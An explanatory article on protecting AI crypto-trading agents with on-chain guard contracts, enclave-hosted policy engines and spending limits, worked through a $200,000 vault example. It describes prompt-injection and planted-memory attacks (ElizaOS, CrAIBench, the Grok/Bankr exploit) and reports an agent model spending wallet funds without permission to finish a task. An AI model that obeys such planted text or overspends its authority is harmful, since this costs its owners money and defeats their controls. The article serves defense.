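# Guard contracts and enclave-hosted policy engines as access control for AI trading agents on blockchains

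## Wallets, guard contracts and enclaves

An AI trading agent is a program, built around a language model, that decides what to buy and sell and carries out the trades itself. On a blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers keep in agreement, it can do this without a broker or a bank. It trades through smart contracts, which are programs stored on the ledger that hold and move assets by fixed rules, and it needs only a key to sign transactions. Without a broker, however, nobody is there to question a strange order. An attacker can plant text in a web page that makes the agent follow the attacker's instructions (prompt injection), the model can misread a price, or a thief can copy the key. Once the network has settled the resulting transaction, nobody can reverse it.

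Two controls restrict an AI trading agent. A guard contract is code on the blockchain that inspects a wallet's transactions and makes any that break a rule fail. A policy engine is software that checks each requested transaction or signature against written rules and allows or refuses it before a key signs. Operators can run the policy engine and keep the signing key inside an enclave (also called a trusted execution environment), a hardware-isolated environment whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter.

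### One trade, from decision to settlement

Take a vault that holds $200,000 in a stablecoin, a token whose issuer undertakes to keep it worth one dollar. Its agent may trade the money against ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and now decides to buy $5,000 worth. Alqithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, a survey of 317 studies, systems and standards, divides the path of such an action into six stages:

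1. Observe: the agent reads balances, prices, pending transactions and any web pages or messages that bear on its task. Planted text enters here.
2. Reason: the model turns this material into a picture of the market and of the vault's position.
3. Plan: the agent picks an exchange and drafts the trade.
4. Authorize: a person, a simulation or a policy engine checks the draft against limits and allowlists, which are lists of permitted contracts, functions, tokens or recipients with everything else refused.
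5. Execute: a key signs, software submits the transaction, and the network runs it.
6. Verify: software confirms that the transaction went through and compares the new balances with the expected ones.

Software has to translate a plan such as "buy $5,000 of ether" into call data, a string of bytes. The first four bytes identify the function to run, and the rest encode the amount, the recipient, the deadline and the slippage limit, which is the minimum the trade must return to go through. Ether has eighteen decimal places and many stablecoins have six, so a slippage limit for ether computed with six decimal places is a trillion times too small and gives no protection.

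The signed transaction usually waits in a public pool where anyone can read it. Traders watch that pool for orders they can exploit, for instance by buying just ahead of a large purchase and reselling to that buyer at a higher price. When a block includes the transaction, every computer on the network runs the same code and arrives at the same result. If a condition checked by a contract fails, the transaction reverts, meaning the network undoes all of its changes and the sender loses only the fee. Guard contracts rely on this to make a bad trade fail while it is still running, because they cannot undo it afterward.

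### Keys, accounts and approvals

A private key is a large secret number that its holder uses to sign transactions. Anyone can check the signature against the matching public key, from which the account's address is derived. The tokens always stay on the ledger, and users hold private keys rather than the cryptocurrency itself, according to *Ethereum accounts*, a page in Ethereum's own documentation.

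A plain account (Ethereum's term is "externally owned account") answers to one private key and has no rules of its own, such as a daily limit or a list of permitted recipients. Giving the agent this key so that it can trade $5,000 therefore gives it control of all $200,000 in the account, along with anything else the account owns now or receives later. The operator can write a limit into the agent's instructions, but a prompt injection may override them, and they don't constrain a thief who has a copy of the key. After a theft, the owner cannot change the account's key and can only try to move the funds before the thief does. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, judges the arrangement a poor fit for autonomous agents for this reason, and Alqithami compares the key to a bearer asset because whoever holds it can use it.

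A smart account is a wallet implemented as a contract. It has no private key, and its code determines which requests it carries out. Under ERC-4337, the most influential standard for such wallets on Ethereum, the agent signs a request called a UserOperation. A service called a bundler packs it into an ordinary transaction and sends it to a shared contract, the EntryPoint. The EntryPoint calls the wallet's validation code and runs the requested action only if validation succeeds.

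This lets the owner give the agent a session key, which the smart account accepts only for stated actions and a stated time. The vault's session key might cover swaps between the stablecoin and ether, on one exchange, up to $5,000 each, until the end of the month. A thief who copies the key could make only those swaps. But Alqithami warns that validation logic with broad authority and weak constraints brings back the risk of the plain account.

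Token approvals can be used to get around limits that seem sound. A stablecoin is a contract with a table of balances. Before an exchange can collect the vault's coins, the vault must call the token's approval function, which names the exchange as a spender and sets a maximum. The exchange can then draw up to that maximum, in this trade or a later one, until the vault lowers or cancels the approval. Many applications request an unlimited amount so that users need to approve only once.

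An approval moves no money, so a rule that counts only outgoing payments lets it pass. The loss comes later, when the attacker sends a transaction directly to the token contract. The vault's code does not run during that transaction, so a guard contract has to block or cap the approval when the vault makes it. Some tokens also accept approvals as signed messages, called permits, which anyone may submit later, so a policy engine needs to inspect messages as well as transactions. Alqithami describes how compromised wallet software could exploit approvals. A user accepts a preview of a simple swap, but the software wraps the swap in a batch that also grants the attacker control over the user's tokens, and the user's valid signature covers both.

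### How an enclave protects a key

A smart account limits what a key can do, but the key still has to be stored somewhere. If it is in the memory of the agent's server, anyone who breaks into that server can copy it, and so can an administrator at the cloud company. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (Michaud, Ramezanian and colleagues, 2025) defines an enclave technology as one that uses hardware to give some assurance that outsiders cannot read or change the data inside, or change the code. The outsiders include the host, which is the machine and system software around the enclave that handle its network traffic and storage.

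*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's version in detail. A separate security processor on the chip creates an encryption key for each virtual machine and never reveals it to the hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer. Data stay readable inside the processor, and an engine in the memory controller encrypts them on their way to the memory modules. With encryption alone, a hostile hypervisor could still replace a new encrypted page with an old one. If that page held the policy engine's count of what the agent had spent today, the count would drop and the agent could spend again. AMD's design therefore keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page of memory and at which address the page belongs, and a mismatch raises a fault.

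An enclave helps an owner only if the owner can tell what is running inside it. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a cryptographic hash of the loaded code, called a measurement. On AMD's chips, the security processor hashes the initial memory page by page and includes each result in the next hash, so changing a single byte gives a different measurement. The measurement covers what the machine loads at launch but not files the program fetches later, so it doesn't verify the trading rules if they are in one of those files.

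Remote attestation lets the vault's owner check the enclave's measurement from elsewhere. The owner sends a random number, and the enclave requests a hardware report containing the measurement and a short piece of data supplied by the enclave, which includes that number. The hardware signs the report with an attestation key. The owner checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, compares the measurement with the one he expects, and looks for his random number, which rules out an old report. The enclave can also include the hash of a newly generated public key. This gives the owner evidence that the matching private key was generated by that code, and he can register the public key with the smart account as the agent's session key. Attestation does not show whether the code is any good, so a policy engine with flawed rules can pass the same checks.

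The private key must also survive a restart, but the enclave can store data only through the host. The usual solution is to seal the key, which means encrypting it so that only an enclave with the right identity can decrypt it. An Intel SGX processor can derive the sealing key from a secret in the chip and the enclave's identity. On Amazon's cloud, a key-management service can require the enclave's measurement to match a stored policy before it decrypts the data. Sealing keeps the data secret, but does not by itself prove that the host has returned the latest copy.

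No enclave technology guarantees that the enclave will keep running. The host controls the power and the network, so it can halt the vault's trading or hold back a transaction that the enclave has already signed.

### Four kinds of enclave, and whom the user still trusts

Michaud and colleagues sort enclave technologies mainly by what they enclose. Four matter most for hosting a policy engine.

| Technology | What it isolates | What enforces the isolation | Whom the user still trusts |
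|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | One program | Intel's processor | Intel, whoever has physical access to the machine, and the program's authors |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | Intel's processor and a software module that runs in a special mode of it | Intel, whoever has physical access, and the authors of everything in the virtual machine |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | AMD's processor, including its security processor | AMD, whoever has physical access, and the authors of everything in the virtual machine |
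| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A small virtual machine split off from a rented one | Amazon's own hypervisor and hardware | Amazon, for the isolation, the building and the attestation, and the authors of the enclave's software |

SGX requires trusting less code than TDX or SEV-SNP. According to *TrEEStealer* (2026), a paper on attacks against SGX and SEV, its design assumes that Intel's processor is the only trusted component. Developers must adapt their programs to SGX, however, and Michaud and colleagues point out that a mistake in the adaptation can leak the secrets it should protect. TDX and SEV-SNP run existing software unchanged, but they bring a complete operating system inside the boundary, so a flaw in that operating system weakens the protection. TDX also relies on SGX enclaves to set up its attestation, according to *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis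 in Academia* (2026). The same paper lists SEV-SNP as available on all three major clouds and TDX on Microsoft's and Google's.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* describes TDX as protection against the host "and physical attacks", but it protects against only some physical attacks. Memory encryption prevents a thief from removing a memory module and reading it elsewhere, as *Proof of Cloud* (2025) explains. It does not reliably stop someone who attaches equipment to the memory of a running machine. Manufacturers exclude such attacks from their guarantees, along with side channels, which are leaks through timing and other traces of computation. Asad and colleagues point out that with SEV-SNP, the same cloud company usually owns the building and runs the hypervisor, so the user relies on the company for physical security while distrusting it as the hypervisor's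 operator.

The user may not know which company hosts the machine. An attestation report does not identify the host, as *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues, 2025) points out. A genuine chip can produce a valid report whether it is in a guarded data centre or an attacker's back room. If a company offers to run the vault's policy engine on TDX or SEV-SNP, the owner needs further evidence of where the machine is.

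According to AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?*, each enclave has no storage of its own and no outside network, only a local connection to the rented machine beside it. The wallet company Turnkey runs its signing and policy engine this way. The Nitro hypervisor both isolates the enclave and produces the signed attestation document, so the user has to trust Amazon for both. AWS says that no employee can log in to these hosts or read a customer's memory. As evidence, its 2026 slides cite a 2023 review of the architecture by the security firm NCC Group, a commitment in the service terms, and formal verification of the isolation software. This is evidence about the design, but a customer still can't check which hypervisor is running under his enclave today, because the attestation measures the customer's software and not Amazon's.

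In return, a valid Nitro attestation places the machine in a facility that Amazon controls, because Nitro Enclaves exist only within Amazon's cloud and AWS does not offer them on Outposts, the racks it installs on customers' premises. This may be the better option for an owner who already trusts Amazon with physical access to the machine, but an owner who wants protection from Amazon itself needs a different one.

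### Where the two controls act on the trade

In the six-stage pipeline, the policy engine runs in the authorize stage, and the enclave's key signs at the start of the execute stage. The guard contract runs at the end of that stage, when the network processes the transaction. Seconds or minutes may pass between signing and execution, and the blockchain's state changes in that time. An attacker can cause this state drift deliberately. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026), a proposal for guarding agents' wallets, lists methods that include placing trades ahead of the victim's, upgrading contracts and changing token settings.

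Suppose ether costs $2,500 and the policy engine simulates the vault's purchase. The simulation returns two ether, so the enclave signs the transaction. Before the trade executes, the owner of a contract on its route replaces the contract's code with a version that sends part of the proceeds elsewhere. The policy engine cannot withdraw the signature, but a guard contract that compares the vault's balances before and after the trade detects the shortfall and reverts the whole transaction.

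A guard contract, however, can read only what is on its own blockchain. It cannot compare quotes from outside exchanges, add up the owner's positions on other networks, or wait for a manager to confirm by telephone. Its rules are also public, so an attacker can study them. A policy engine can do all three tasks while keeping its rules private, and its refusals cost no network fee. But it gets its blockchain data through the host, from a node that the operator must trust or verify, and it checks only the requests that reach it. If the owner keeps a spare key outside the enclave, transactions signed with that key bypass the policy engine, but a guard contract on the wallet can still stop them.

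Gong and Alqithami both therefore conclude that fixed limits belong in the wallet and that rules needing outside context belong in off-chain software. Neither control can establish why the agent requested a trade. Gong notes that a smart contract cannot determine whether a malicious web page has manipulated the model. A policy engine is hardly better able to detect this when it receives a well-formed request for a permitted swap.

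Guard contracts and enclaves also fail differently. An attacker who extracts the session key from a broken enclave can bypass the policy engine, but every swap he signs must still pass the $5,000 limit in the wallet's guard contract. Unless the contract also limits the number of swaps, he can trade up to $200,000 in forty swaps.

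## Deciding what the agent could lose, and to whom

The right rules for a vault depend on what could make it lose money. Besides prompt injections, model errors and stolen keys, the owner has to consider planted memories, stolen operator logins, a dishonest host and traders who exploit the agent's orders. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of agents that handle money, describes 12 routes by which a failure in one part of such a system causes harm in another. It also grades agents by autonomy, from level 0, where people take every action, to level 3, where people set only goals and constraints. The vault's agent is at level 2 because it trades by itself within a policy and its owner reviews the results periodically. Nobody checks a trade before it happens, so the rules have to limit the damage a bad one can do.

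### Planted instructions and planted memories

An attacker can sometimes get an agent to send money just by asking. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) built an agent with ElizaOS, an open-source framework whose bots together managed more than $25 million, and connected it to an X account and an Ethereum wallet. A reply on X asked the agent to transfer 0.001 ether to "my other account", and it did so, first on a test network and then on Ethereum itself with real money. The researchers then marked text from X as untrusted data and told the model not to follow instructions in it. This stopped the attack unless the agent's owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel. In that case, the agent had the transfer in its memory, and the attacker's request looked similar.

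The researchers then attacked the memory itself. ElizaOS kept its conversation history in one database for all users and platforms. On Discord, a chat service, they posted a message containing fake history in ElizaOS's own format, followed by a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question and stored the whole message. When another user later asked it on X to send ether, the agent retrieved the fake history and sent the ether (on a test network) to the attacker's address. That user's request was genuine, so a filter on incoming messages would not have flagged it.

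To measure how often this works, Patlan and colleagues built the CrAIBench benchmark. Its main part has 135 multi-step tasks, such as checking the price of ether and placing an order to match the trend, and 564 attacks on them. They tested two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models with three sets of instructions: a plain one, one that warned about harmful instructions, and one that told the agent to ask the user before any financial transaction. Ordinary prompt injection almost never worked against Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest of the four, but planted memories worked 55.1% of the time. *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, by d'Oleire Uquillas, explains that asking the user to confirm didn't help much because the agent would ask for permission and still fill in the attacker's address as the default.

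Further training on examples of the attack worked better. It cut the success rate of planted memories from 85.1% to 1.7% in a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct. But that test used 31 single-step tasks, and a trading agent's work usually takes several steps.

All of these models are long out of date, so 55.1% is not an estimate for a current agent. The benchmark also put the false memory directly into the model's input, so it measures how often a planted memory succeeds once the agent has retrieved it, not how easily an attacker can plant one. The result still matters to the vault's owner because the same remedy works at any success rate. If the wallet can pay only its owner, a transfer to an address from a false memory reverts. One attack in the benchmark cited the user's security policy as a reason to buy a token called PHISH instead of ether. An allowlist of two tokens would block that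 trade.

On May 4, 2026, an attacker took tokens worth between $155,000 and $200,000 from a crypto wallet without stealing a key. Bankr, a service that carries out crypto transactions requested in ordinary language, had automatically created the wallet for the X account of the AI model Grok. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, the attacker posted a message in Morse code, which Grok translated in a public reply. The reply tagged Bankr's bot and asked it to send 3 billion DRB tokens to the attacker, and the bot did. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* adds that the attacker had first unlocked the wallet's transfer functions by giving it a membership token. About 80% of the money came back.

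A list of permitted recipients would have stopped the payment. Bankr's developer said an earlier version of the bot had ignored replies from Grok to prevent such payments, but this protection was missing after a rewrite. Rewriting the bot would not have removed a rule in the wallet contract.

### Mistakes with no attacker

The best-documented loss of 2026 did not involve an attack. In February the developer of Lobstar Wilde, an agent with its own X account, gave it a wallet holding $50,000 and told it to do as it liked. A stranger created a cryptocurrency in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply. The agent began buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token at a time and sending it to people who begged for money on X.

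*My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by the agent's developer, pashpashpash, traces the loss to a software crash. A tool name longer than the 200-character limit had made the agent's session unusable, so the developer started a new one. The agent reread its old conversations and resumed its giveaways, but it had lost track of the 52 million tokens it already owned. When someone asked for about $320, it bought roughly $300 worth of the token and checked its balance only afterward. It mistook the whole balance for what it had just bought and sent all of it.

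Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) values the transfer at $441,788 and reports that the recipient sold part of the tokens for about $40,000. The $441,788 is a market price multiplied by a very large number of tokens, and the owner might not have been able to sell them at that price either.

A cap of $500 per transfer would have stopped the mistake and let the giveaways continue. A recipient allowlist would also have stopped it, but would have prevented the agent from paying strangers, which was the purpose of the exercise. A trading vault has no reason to pay strangers, so its owner can use an allowlist without losing anything the vault needs.

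A model may also spend money without permission in order to finish a task. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that an internal OpenAI model did this in June 2026, spending from a wallet on a test network to pay the fees for testing a trading app.

### Stolen logins, stolen keys and other traders

On March 18, 2025, AIXBT, a bot that posts commentary on crypto markets, lost about 55 ether, then worth roughly $100,000. Accounts of the cause conflict. According to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025), the bot's maintainer blamed unauthorized access to its dashboard and denied that anyone had manipulated the agent. The Block also reported that two malicious replies prompted the bot to send the money, and noted that no detailed technical breakdown existed. Either way, the ether went to an outside address,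 so a wallet that could pay only its owner would have prevented the loss. With only a $10,000 cap per payment, the thief could still have taken the full amount in about ten payments.

What an intruder can do with an operator's login depends on what the dashboard controls. If it only passes requests to the agent, every rule still applies. If it can edit the policy engine's rules, the intruder will remove them first, and only the wallet's limits will remain, which help only if the same login cannot change them too.

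A thief with a stolen session key can make only permitted swaps, and the owner can revoke the key. Losing the owner's key is far more dangerous because whoever holds it can replace the guard contract, so it should never be on the agent's server.

Other traders can profit at the vault's expense without having access to it. They can watch the public pool of pending transactions and buy just ahead of the vault's orders, or they can provoke an order. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a study of AI agents that trade options, describes an attacker who works out an agent's habits from its past orders, publishes news that will trigger a purchase, and then takes the other side of the trade. This is harder in a busy market, but every trade the vault makes is on a public ledger, so an attacker has a complete record from which to work out its habits.

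| Threat | Guard contract | Policy engine in an enclave | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or planted memory | Reverts payments to strangers and badly priced swaps | Refuses them before signing | The attacker chooses swaps that the rules permit |
| Model's own mistake | Applies the same limits | Can hold an unusual trade for a person to approve | Poor trades within the limits |
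| Model spending without permission | Limits what it can do with this vault | Refuses requests outside the rules | The model uses other wallets it can reach |
| Stolen operator login | Works if the login cannot change it | Fails if the login can edit its rules | Permitted swaps, or total loss if the login controls both |
| Stolen session key | Limits the thief to permitted swaps | Makes the key hard to steal, but cannot stop a thief who has it | Permitted swaps until the owner revokes the key |
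| Stolen owner's key | No protection if this key can change the rules | No protection | Total loss |
| Dishonest host | Checks limits and prices on the blockchain | Keeps the key secret, but may approve a trade on false data | The host delays or halts trading |
| Traders who exploit the agent's orders | Limits the loss on each swap | Can refuse a swap when prices elsewhere are better | Losses within the price tolerance |
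| Fall in the price of ether | No protection from swap limits | Can stop further purchases | The ether already in the vault loses value |

Neither control protects the vault if someone steals an owner's key that can change the rules, or if the ether the vault already holds falls in value. The owner has to guard against theft by storing the key safely, and the fall in value is an ordinary investment risk. Neither control can detect why the agent requested a permitted swap, so the owner can only limit how much such swaps can lose, which requires a different rule from a cap on their size.

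### Limits on size and limits on loss

Much of the existing trading software lacks both kinds of limit. Wang and Saxena screened 765 GitHub repositories and found 215 that qualified as options-trading agents or tools for them. They scored 26 systems on 18 safeguards. The sample included eight broker interfaces for AI agents, two academic systems, the seven open-source projects with at least 20 stars, and nine less popular projects chosen for their variety of design. Most of these systems trade through brokers instead of on a blockchain, but they read the same kinds of untrusted text as blockchain agents do.

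Of the 22 systems that can place orders, ten enforce a limit outside the model before an order goes out. This makes the field look better than it is, because six of the ten are hand-picked projects, and only four of the 15 broker interfaces and popular projects have such a limit. None of the 26 systems authenticates the sources of its text or checks market data against a second feed, and 17 can trade without requiring any human step. Some confirmation steps are also weak. The broker tastytrade requires a trial run before each order, but the agent can request the trial run itself and then use the resulting token to place the order.

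Thirteen of the 22 systems can reach an unlimited loss, and four of those thirteen cap the size of an order. Wang and Saxena show how a size cap can fail to limit losses. Suppose an agent plans to sell an option that may oblige it to buy 100 shares at $100 each, and to buy a second option that lets it sell them at $95. It would collect $1 a share for the pair, so it could lose at most $400. An attacker then publishes a true but slanted article about how rarely the second option pays out, and the agent decides not to buy that option. On the study's figures, this raises the worst loss to $9,900. The agent still expects the same market movement and still sells one contract, so a cap on contracts lets the order through. A rule that computes the worst loss from the whole order would catch the problem, but only four of the 22 systems have one.

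The study scored published designs at one point in time, so a running system may have more safeguards or fewer. One person and a language model did the scoring, and the study did not measure how far a second person would have agreed. Wang and Saxena found no public report of a loss by an autonomous options agent. Their counts are evidence that safeguards are missing, but they do not measure how often attackers exploit the gaps.

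The vault trades no options, but a size cap has the same weakness there. A rule that lets the agent spend $10,000 on ether does not determine how much ether the vault receives.

### What the $200,000 vault can lose

Suppose the vault holds its $200,000 in USDC, a dollar stablecoin, and WETH, which is ether wrapped in a token contract so that exchanges can handle it like other tokens. The owner gives the agent more room than the earlier $5,000 a trade, but adds a daily total and a price check:

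- The agent may only swap USDC for WETH or WETH for USDC.
- A trade may be worth at most $10,000.
- All trades in a day, in both directions, may add up to at most $40,000.
- Each trade must return at least 99% of what it would return at a reference price.
- Withdrawals go only to the owner.

If WETH costs $2,500, then $10,000 should buy four WETH. The price check accepts 3.96, so the vault can lose 0.04 WETH, or $100. Four such trades use up the daily total. In general, if *V* is the most the agent may trade in a day and *r* is the smallest fraction a trade must return, the largest daily loss from bad prices is

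*V* × (1 − *r*) = $40,000 × (1 − 0.99) = $400.

Some of this is an ordinary cost of trading. An exchange that charges 0.3% takes $30 of every $10,000, and network fees are extra. An attacker who takes the rest every day breaks no rule, and the losses can add up to $12,000 in 30 days, or 6% of the vault.

Without the price check, an attacker could steer the agent to a small exchange pool that he controls, where WETH costs a hundred times the market price. He would keep nearly all the money the agent spent there, and the vault could lose $40,000 a day. At that rate it would be empty in five days, even though the agent traded only permitted tokens in permitted amounts. The price check cuts the worst day's loss by a factor of 100.

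The daily total matters as well, because an attacker who controls the agent can make it buy and sell WETH repeatedly, losing $100 on each trade. Without a daily total, 400 trades would cost the vault $40,000 even with the price check in place.

The $400 figure also assumes that the reference price is correct. Suppose an attacker raises it by 10%, to $2,750, while WETH actually trades at $2,500. The contract calculates that $10,000 should buy about 3.64 WETH and accepts as little as 3.6, which is worth $9,000. The vault can then lose $1,000 on each purchase and $4,000 a day, ten times the intended maximum.

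The calculation also leaves out market losses. If the agent has moved the whole vault into WETH and ether falls by 20%, the owner loses $40,000 even though no trade broke a rule.

An owner can also choose the loss he will accept and work backward to the daily total. If he checks the vault once a week, bad trades could cost him $2,800 before he notices. To limit that loss to $1,000, he would have to lower the daily total to about $14,300, because losing 1% of that amount every day for seven days comes to about $1,000. He could instead raise the minimum return from 99% to 99.5%, which would halve the possible loss, but more of the agent's legitimate trades would then revert when the price of ether moved quickly.

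## Writing limits into the wallet contract

The limits chosen for the $200,000 vault all depend on things a contract can read while a transaction runs, such as the caller, the call data, its own token balances, the time, and a price published on the blockchain. In pseudocode, they look like this:

```
swap(target, function, sell, buy, amount, recipient)
    require caller is the agent's key, and the key has not expired
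    require target is EXCHANGE and function is SWAP
    require the pair is USDC to WETH or WETH to USDC
    require recipient is this vault

    price = reference price of WETH in dollars (fail if out of date)
    value = amount in dollars at this price
    require value <= 10,000
    require total of last 24 hours + value <= 40,000
    record value and the current time

    expected = what amount should buy at this price
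    before = vault's balance of the token it is buying
    approve EXCHANGE for exactly amount
    run the swap
    set the approval to zero
    require balance now - before >= 0.99 x expected

withdraw(token, amount)
    require caller is the owner's key
    send amount of token to OWNER
```

If any `require` line fails, the whole transaction reverts.

The agent still limits slippage by setting a minimum output for each swap, but an attacker who controls the agent can set that minimum to zero. The vault therefore calculates its own minimum from the reference price and compares its balance before and after the trade to check that it received at least that much. If the result doesn't meet this requirement, called a post-condition, the whole transaction is undone. The vault here uses a fixed percentage, but software can also derive a post-condition for each trade from a simulation.

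The contract adds each trade to the daily total before running it. Otherwise, in wallets that accept a signed request from any sender, a thief with the agent's key could start a second trade from inside the first, while the total still excluded the first. If the swap fails, the network also reverses the addition, so failed trades don't count toward the daily limit.

Withdrawals don't depend on the reference price. If they did, the owner could not get his money out when the price source stopped working.

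### Why the daily total should not reset at midnight

The simplest daily counter resets at midnight. An attacker who controls the agent can then make four $10,000 trades at 23:58 and four more at 00:01, moving $80,000 through the vault within minutes. With the price check in place, this doubles the possible loss from $400 to $800. If the price check has a flaw, the attacker can take most of the $80,000 before the owner can react.

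A rolling window counts the trades of the previous 24 hours instead. At 00:01 the total is still $40,000, and the contract refuses further trades until 23:58 that evening. For a new trade of value *v* at time *t*, the rule is

*v* + (sum of all trades made after *t* − 24 hours) ≤ $40,000.

No 24-hour period can then exceed the limit, because the check on the last trade in the period counted all the others.

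The drawback is that the contract has to store every recent trade and add them up, which costs network fees. An attacker could make the list very long with tiny trades, but a minimum trade of $1,000 would keep it to 40 entries. The contract can instead store one total per hour and add up the totals for the current hour and the 24 before it. This never lets more than $40,000 through in 24 hours, although a trade may count against the limit for almost 25.

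### Safe guards

An owner can avoid writing all of this from scratch by using Safe, a widely used smart account that carries out a transaction once a set number of its owners have signed it. Owners can attach a guard contract to the account. According to Safe Foundation's *Guards*, a guard can inspect a transaction's target, call data, value and type beforehand, and check the wallet's final state afterward. It can also keep its own records, so it could store the vault's 24-hour total.

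Ready-made guards are simpler than this. *A Safe Native Solution to the Bybit Hack*, by Ackee, a security firm that audits Safe's contracts, reproduces the code of one called ScopeGuard. ScopeGuard lists the permitted targets and, for each target, the permitted functions and whether the wallet may send it ether. But it does not check function arguments. The vault must be able to call USDC's approval function to trade, so ScopeGuard would let a hijacked agent use that function to approve an attacker to spend its whole USDC balance. The vault's owner would need a custom guard that checks the spender and the amount.

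The owners can also remove a guard with a Safe transaction that sets the guard's address to zero (Safe, *setGuard*). In a tutorial by Safe, one test confirms that Alice, the wallet's only owner, can do this with her signature alone. The agent's key must therefore not be enough to approve a Safe transaction by itself.

One solution is to give the agent access through a module, a contract that the Safe allows to act without the owners' signatures. But an ordinary guard checks only transactions that the owners sign, so the agent's trades would bypass it. Safe Foundation's *Introducing Safe v1.5.0* (2025) announced module guards, which check every transaction from a module. To guard both kinds of transaction, the owners need v1.5.0 or later and have to set both kinds of guard. On an older Safe, the module has to enforce all the limits.

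A mistake in a guard can be as costly as a theft, because a guard that rejects every transaction locks the money in the wallet. Safe Foundation advises owners to use audited guards and plan for recovery. An owner can test a new guard, including the transaction that removes it, on a wallet holding a few dollars.

Safe's newest service uses a guard to enforce checks made by outside validators. Safe Foundation's *SAFENET // AEGIS* describes a network that checks transactions for a small fee and is live on Ethereum, Gnosis Chain and Arbitrum. According to The Block, the network's validators sign a statement that a transaction has passed their checks, and a guard on the wallet looks for that statement. This may catch a malicious contract that the owner has never heard of, but it does not replace the owner's own limits, because a badly priced swap on a reputable exchange might look harmless to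 the validators.

### What a guard would have refused at Bybit

On February 21, 2025, attackers stole more than $1.4 billion from a Safe wallet belonging to the exchange Bybit, the largest cryptocurrency theft recorded by then. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs how they did it without stealing a signer's key.

The theft depended on delegatecall, an operation in which a contract runs another contract's code as if it were its own. The borrowed code can change the caller's records and spend the caller's money, whereas a contract reached through an ordinary call can change only its own records.

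The attackers had broken into a Safe developer's computer and altered the code of Safe's website, which still worked normally for everyone except Bybit. When Bybit's signers approved what appeared to be a routine transfer, the altered code replaced the destination with the attackers' contract and changed the operation type from 0, an ordinary call, to 1, a delegatecall. The attackers' contract had a function that looked like a token transfer but overwrote the first storage slot of Bybit's wallet, which held the address of the program that the wallet ran. Once that slot pointed to the attackers' program, they could withdraw everything.

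Safe's tutorial builds a guard that would have stopped this transaction. The guard's only rule is to revert if the operation type is delegatecall. The false information on the signers' screens would have made no difference, because the guard reads the transaction the wallet is about to run.

Rivas and colleagues found that Bybit had made a legitimate delegatecall on January 14 to move some tokens, which a complete ban on delegatecalls would also have blocked. ScopeGuard can permit delegatecalls only to named contracts. If Bybit had listed the January transaction's target, ScopeGuard would have allowed that transaction and still blocked the call to the attackers' contract.

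Ackee argues that guards could have "outright prevented" the loss. A guard that only banned delegatecall would have blocked the transaction used against Bybit, but not the same deception carried out with ordinary calls. The attackers could have shown the signers a routine transfer while having them sign a payment of ether to the attackers, or a call to the wallet that removed the guard. A list of permitted recipients that excluded the attackers and the wallet itself would have blocked both.

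### Zodiac Roles

Roles, a contract made by Gnosis Guild, gives the agent limited access to a Safe without making it an owner. The owner creates a role, assigns it to the agent's address and lists what the role may do. The agent's own account needs only enough ether to pay network fees.

Unlike ScopeGuard, Roles can check a function's arguments. Gnosis Guild's *Conditions* gives an example close to the vault's rules. A role may use one function of the exchange Balancer to swap between WETH and the dollar stablecoin DAI, in either direction. The wallet must be both sender and recipient. The vault's owner would replace DAI with USDC and add a rule that calls to the approval function may name only the exchange as spender.

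Roles can also check prices. A condition can compare two amounts in the call data after a separate contract converts them to a common unit, as Gnosis Guild's *Price Adapters* explains. For the vault, the condition would require the slippage limit in each swap to be at least 99% of the fair amount. This is weaker than the balance check in the pseudocode because it relies on the exchange to enforce the slippage limit. The price features appear in preview documentation for version 3 of Roles, so the owner should confirm that the release he installs includes them.

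Roles can limit daily totals through allowances. Gnosis Guild's *Allowances* lists their settings, which include the amount of each refill, the time between refills and a maximum for the unused balance. An allowance can count several tokens in dollars, so one total could cover both directions of the vault's trading. But refills come at fixed intervals, so if the owner sets a refill of $40,000 every 24 hours, the agent can spend $40,000 just before a refill and another $40,000 just after it, as with the midnight counter.

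The owner can't fix this by adding a rolling window as a custom condition, since Gnosis Guild warns that custom conditions must not keep running records. They have no way to know whether the transaction they are checking will succeed. He can instead make the refills smaller and more frequent. With a maximum balance of $20,000 and a refill of $833 every hour, the agent can trade at most

$20,000 + 24 × $833 = $39,992

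in any 24 hours. In return, it can never trade more than about $20,000 at once, even after a quiet week.

Detailed permissions need updating. The organization behind ENS, a service that gives blockchain addresses readable names, uses Roles to limit the manager of its endowment. coltron.eth's *Endowment permissions to karpatkey* is the eighth update to those permissions. It removes outdated permissions and lets the manager trade two more tokens, among other changes. An agent that trades one pair on one exchange will need far fewer updates, but its owner must still change the rules if the exchange moves to a new contract.

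Roles is also hard to use with ERC-4337, the standard under which an agent signs requests for a smart account. *OBRA update*, an undated post on Safe's forum, concluded that making the two compatible would require a major reworking of the Roles contracts.

### Session keys in modular accounts

An owner with an ERC-4337 account can use a session-key module instead. ERC-4337 lets each account set its own rules for which requests are valid, and makers of smart accounts built incompatible modules. *ERC-7579* sets a common interface so that one module can work with many accounts. *ERC-6900* serves the same purpose, and its examples of modules include session keys and spending limits.

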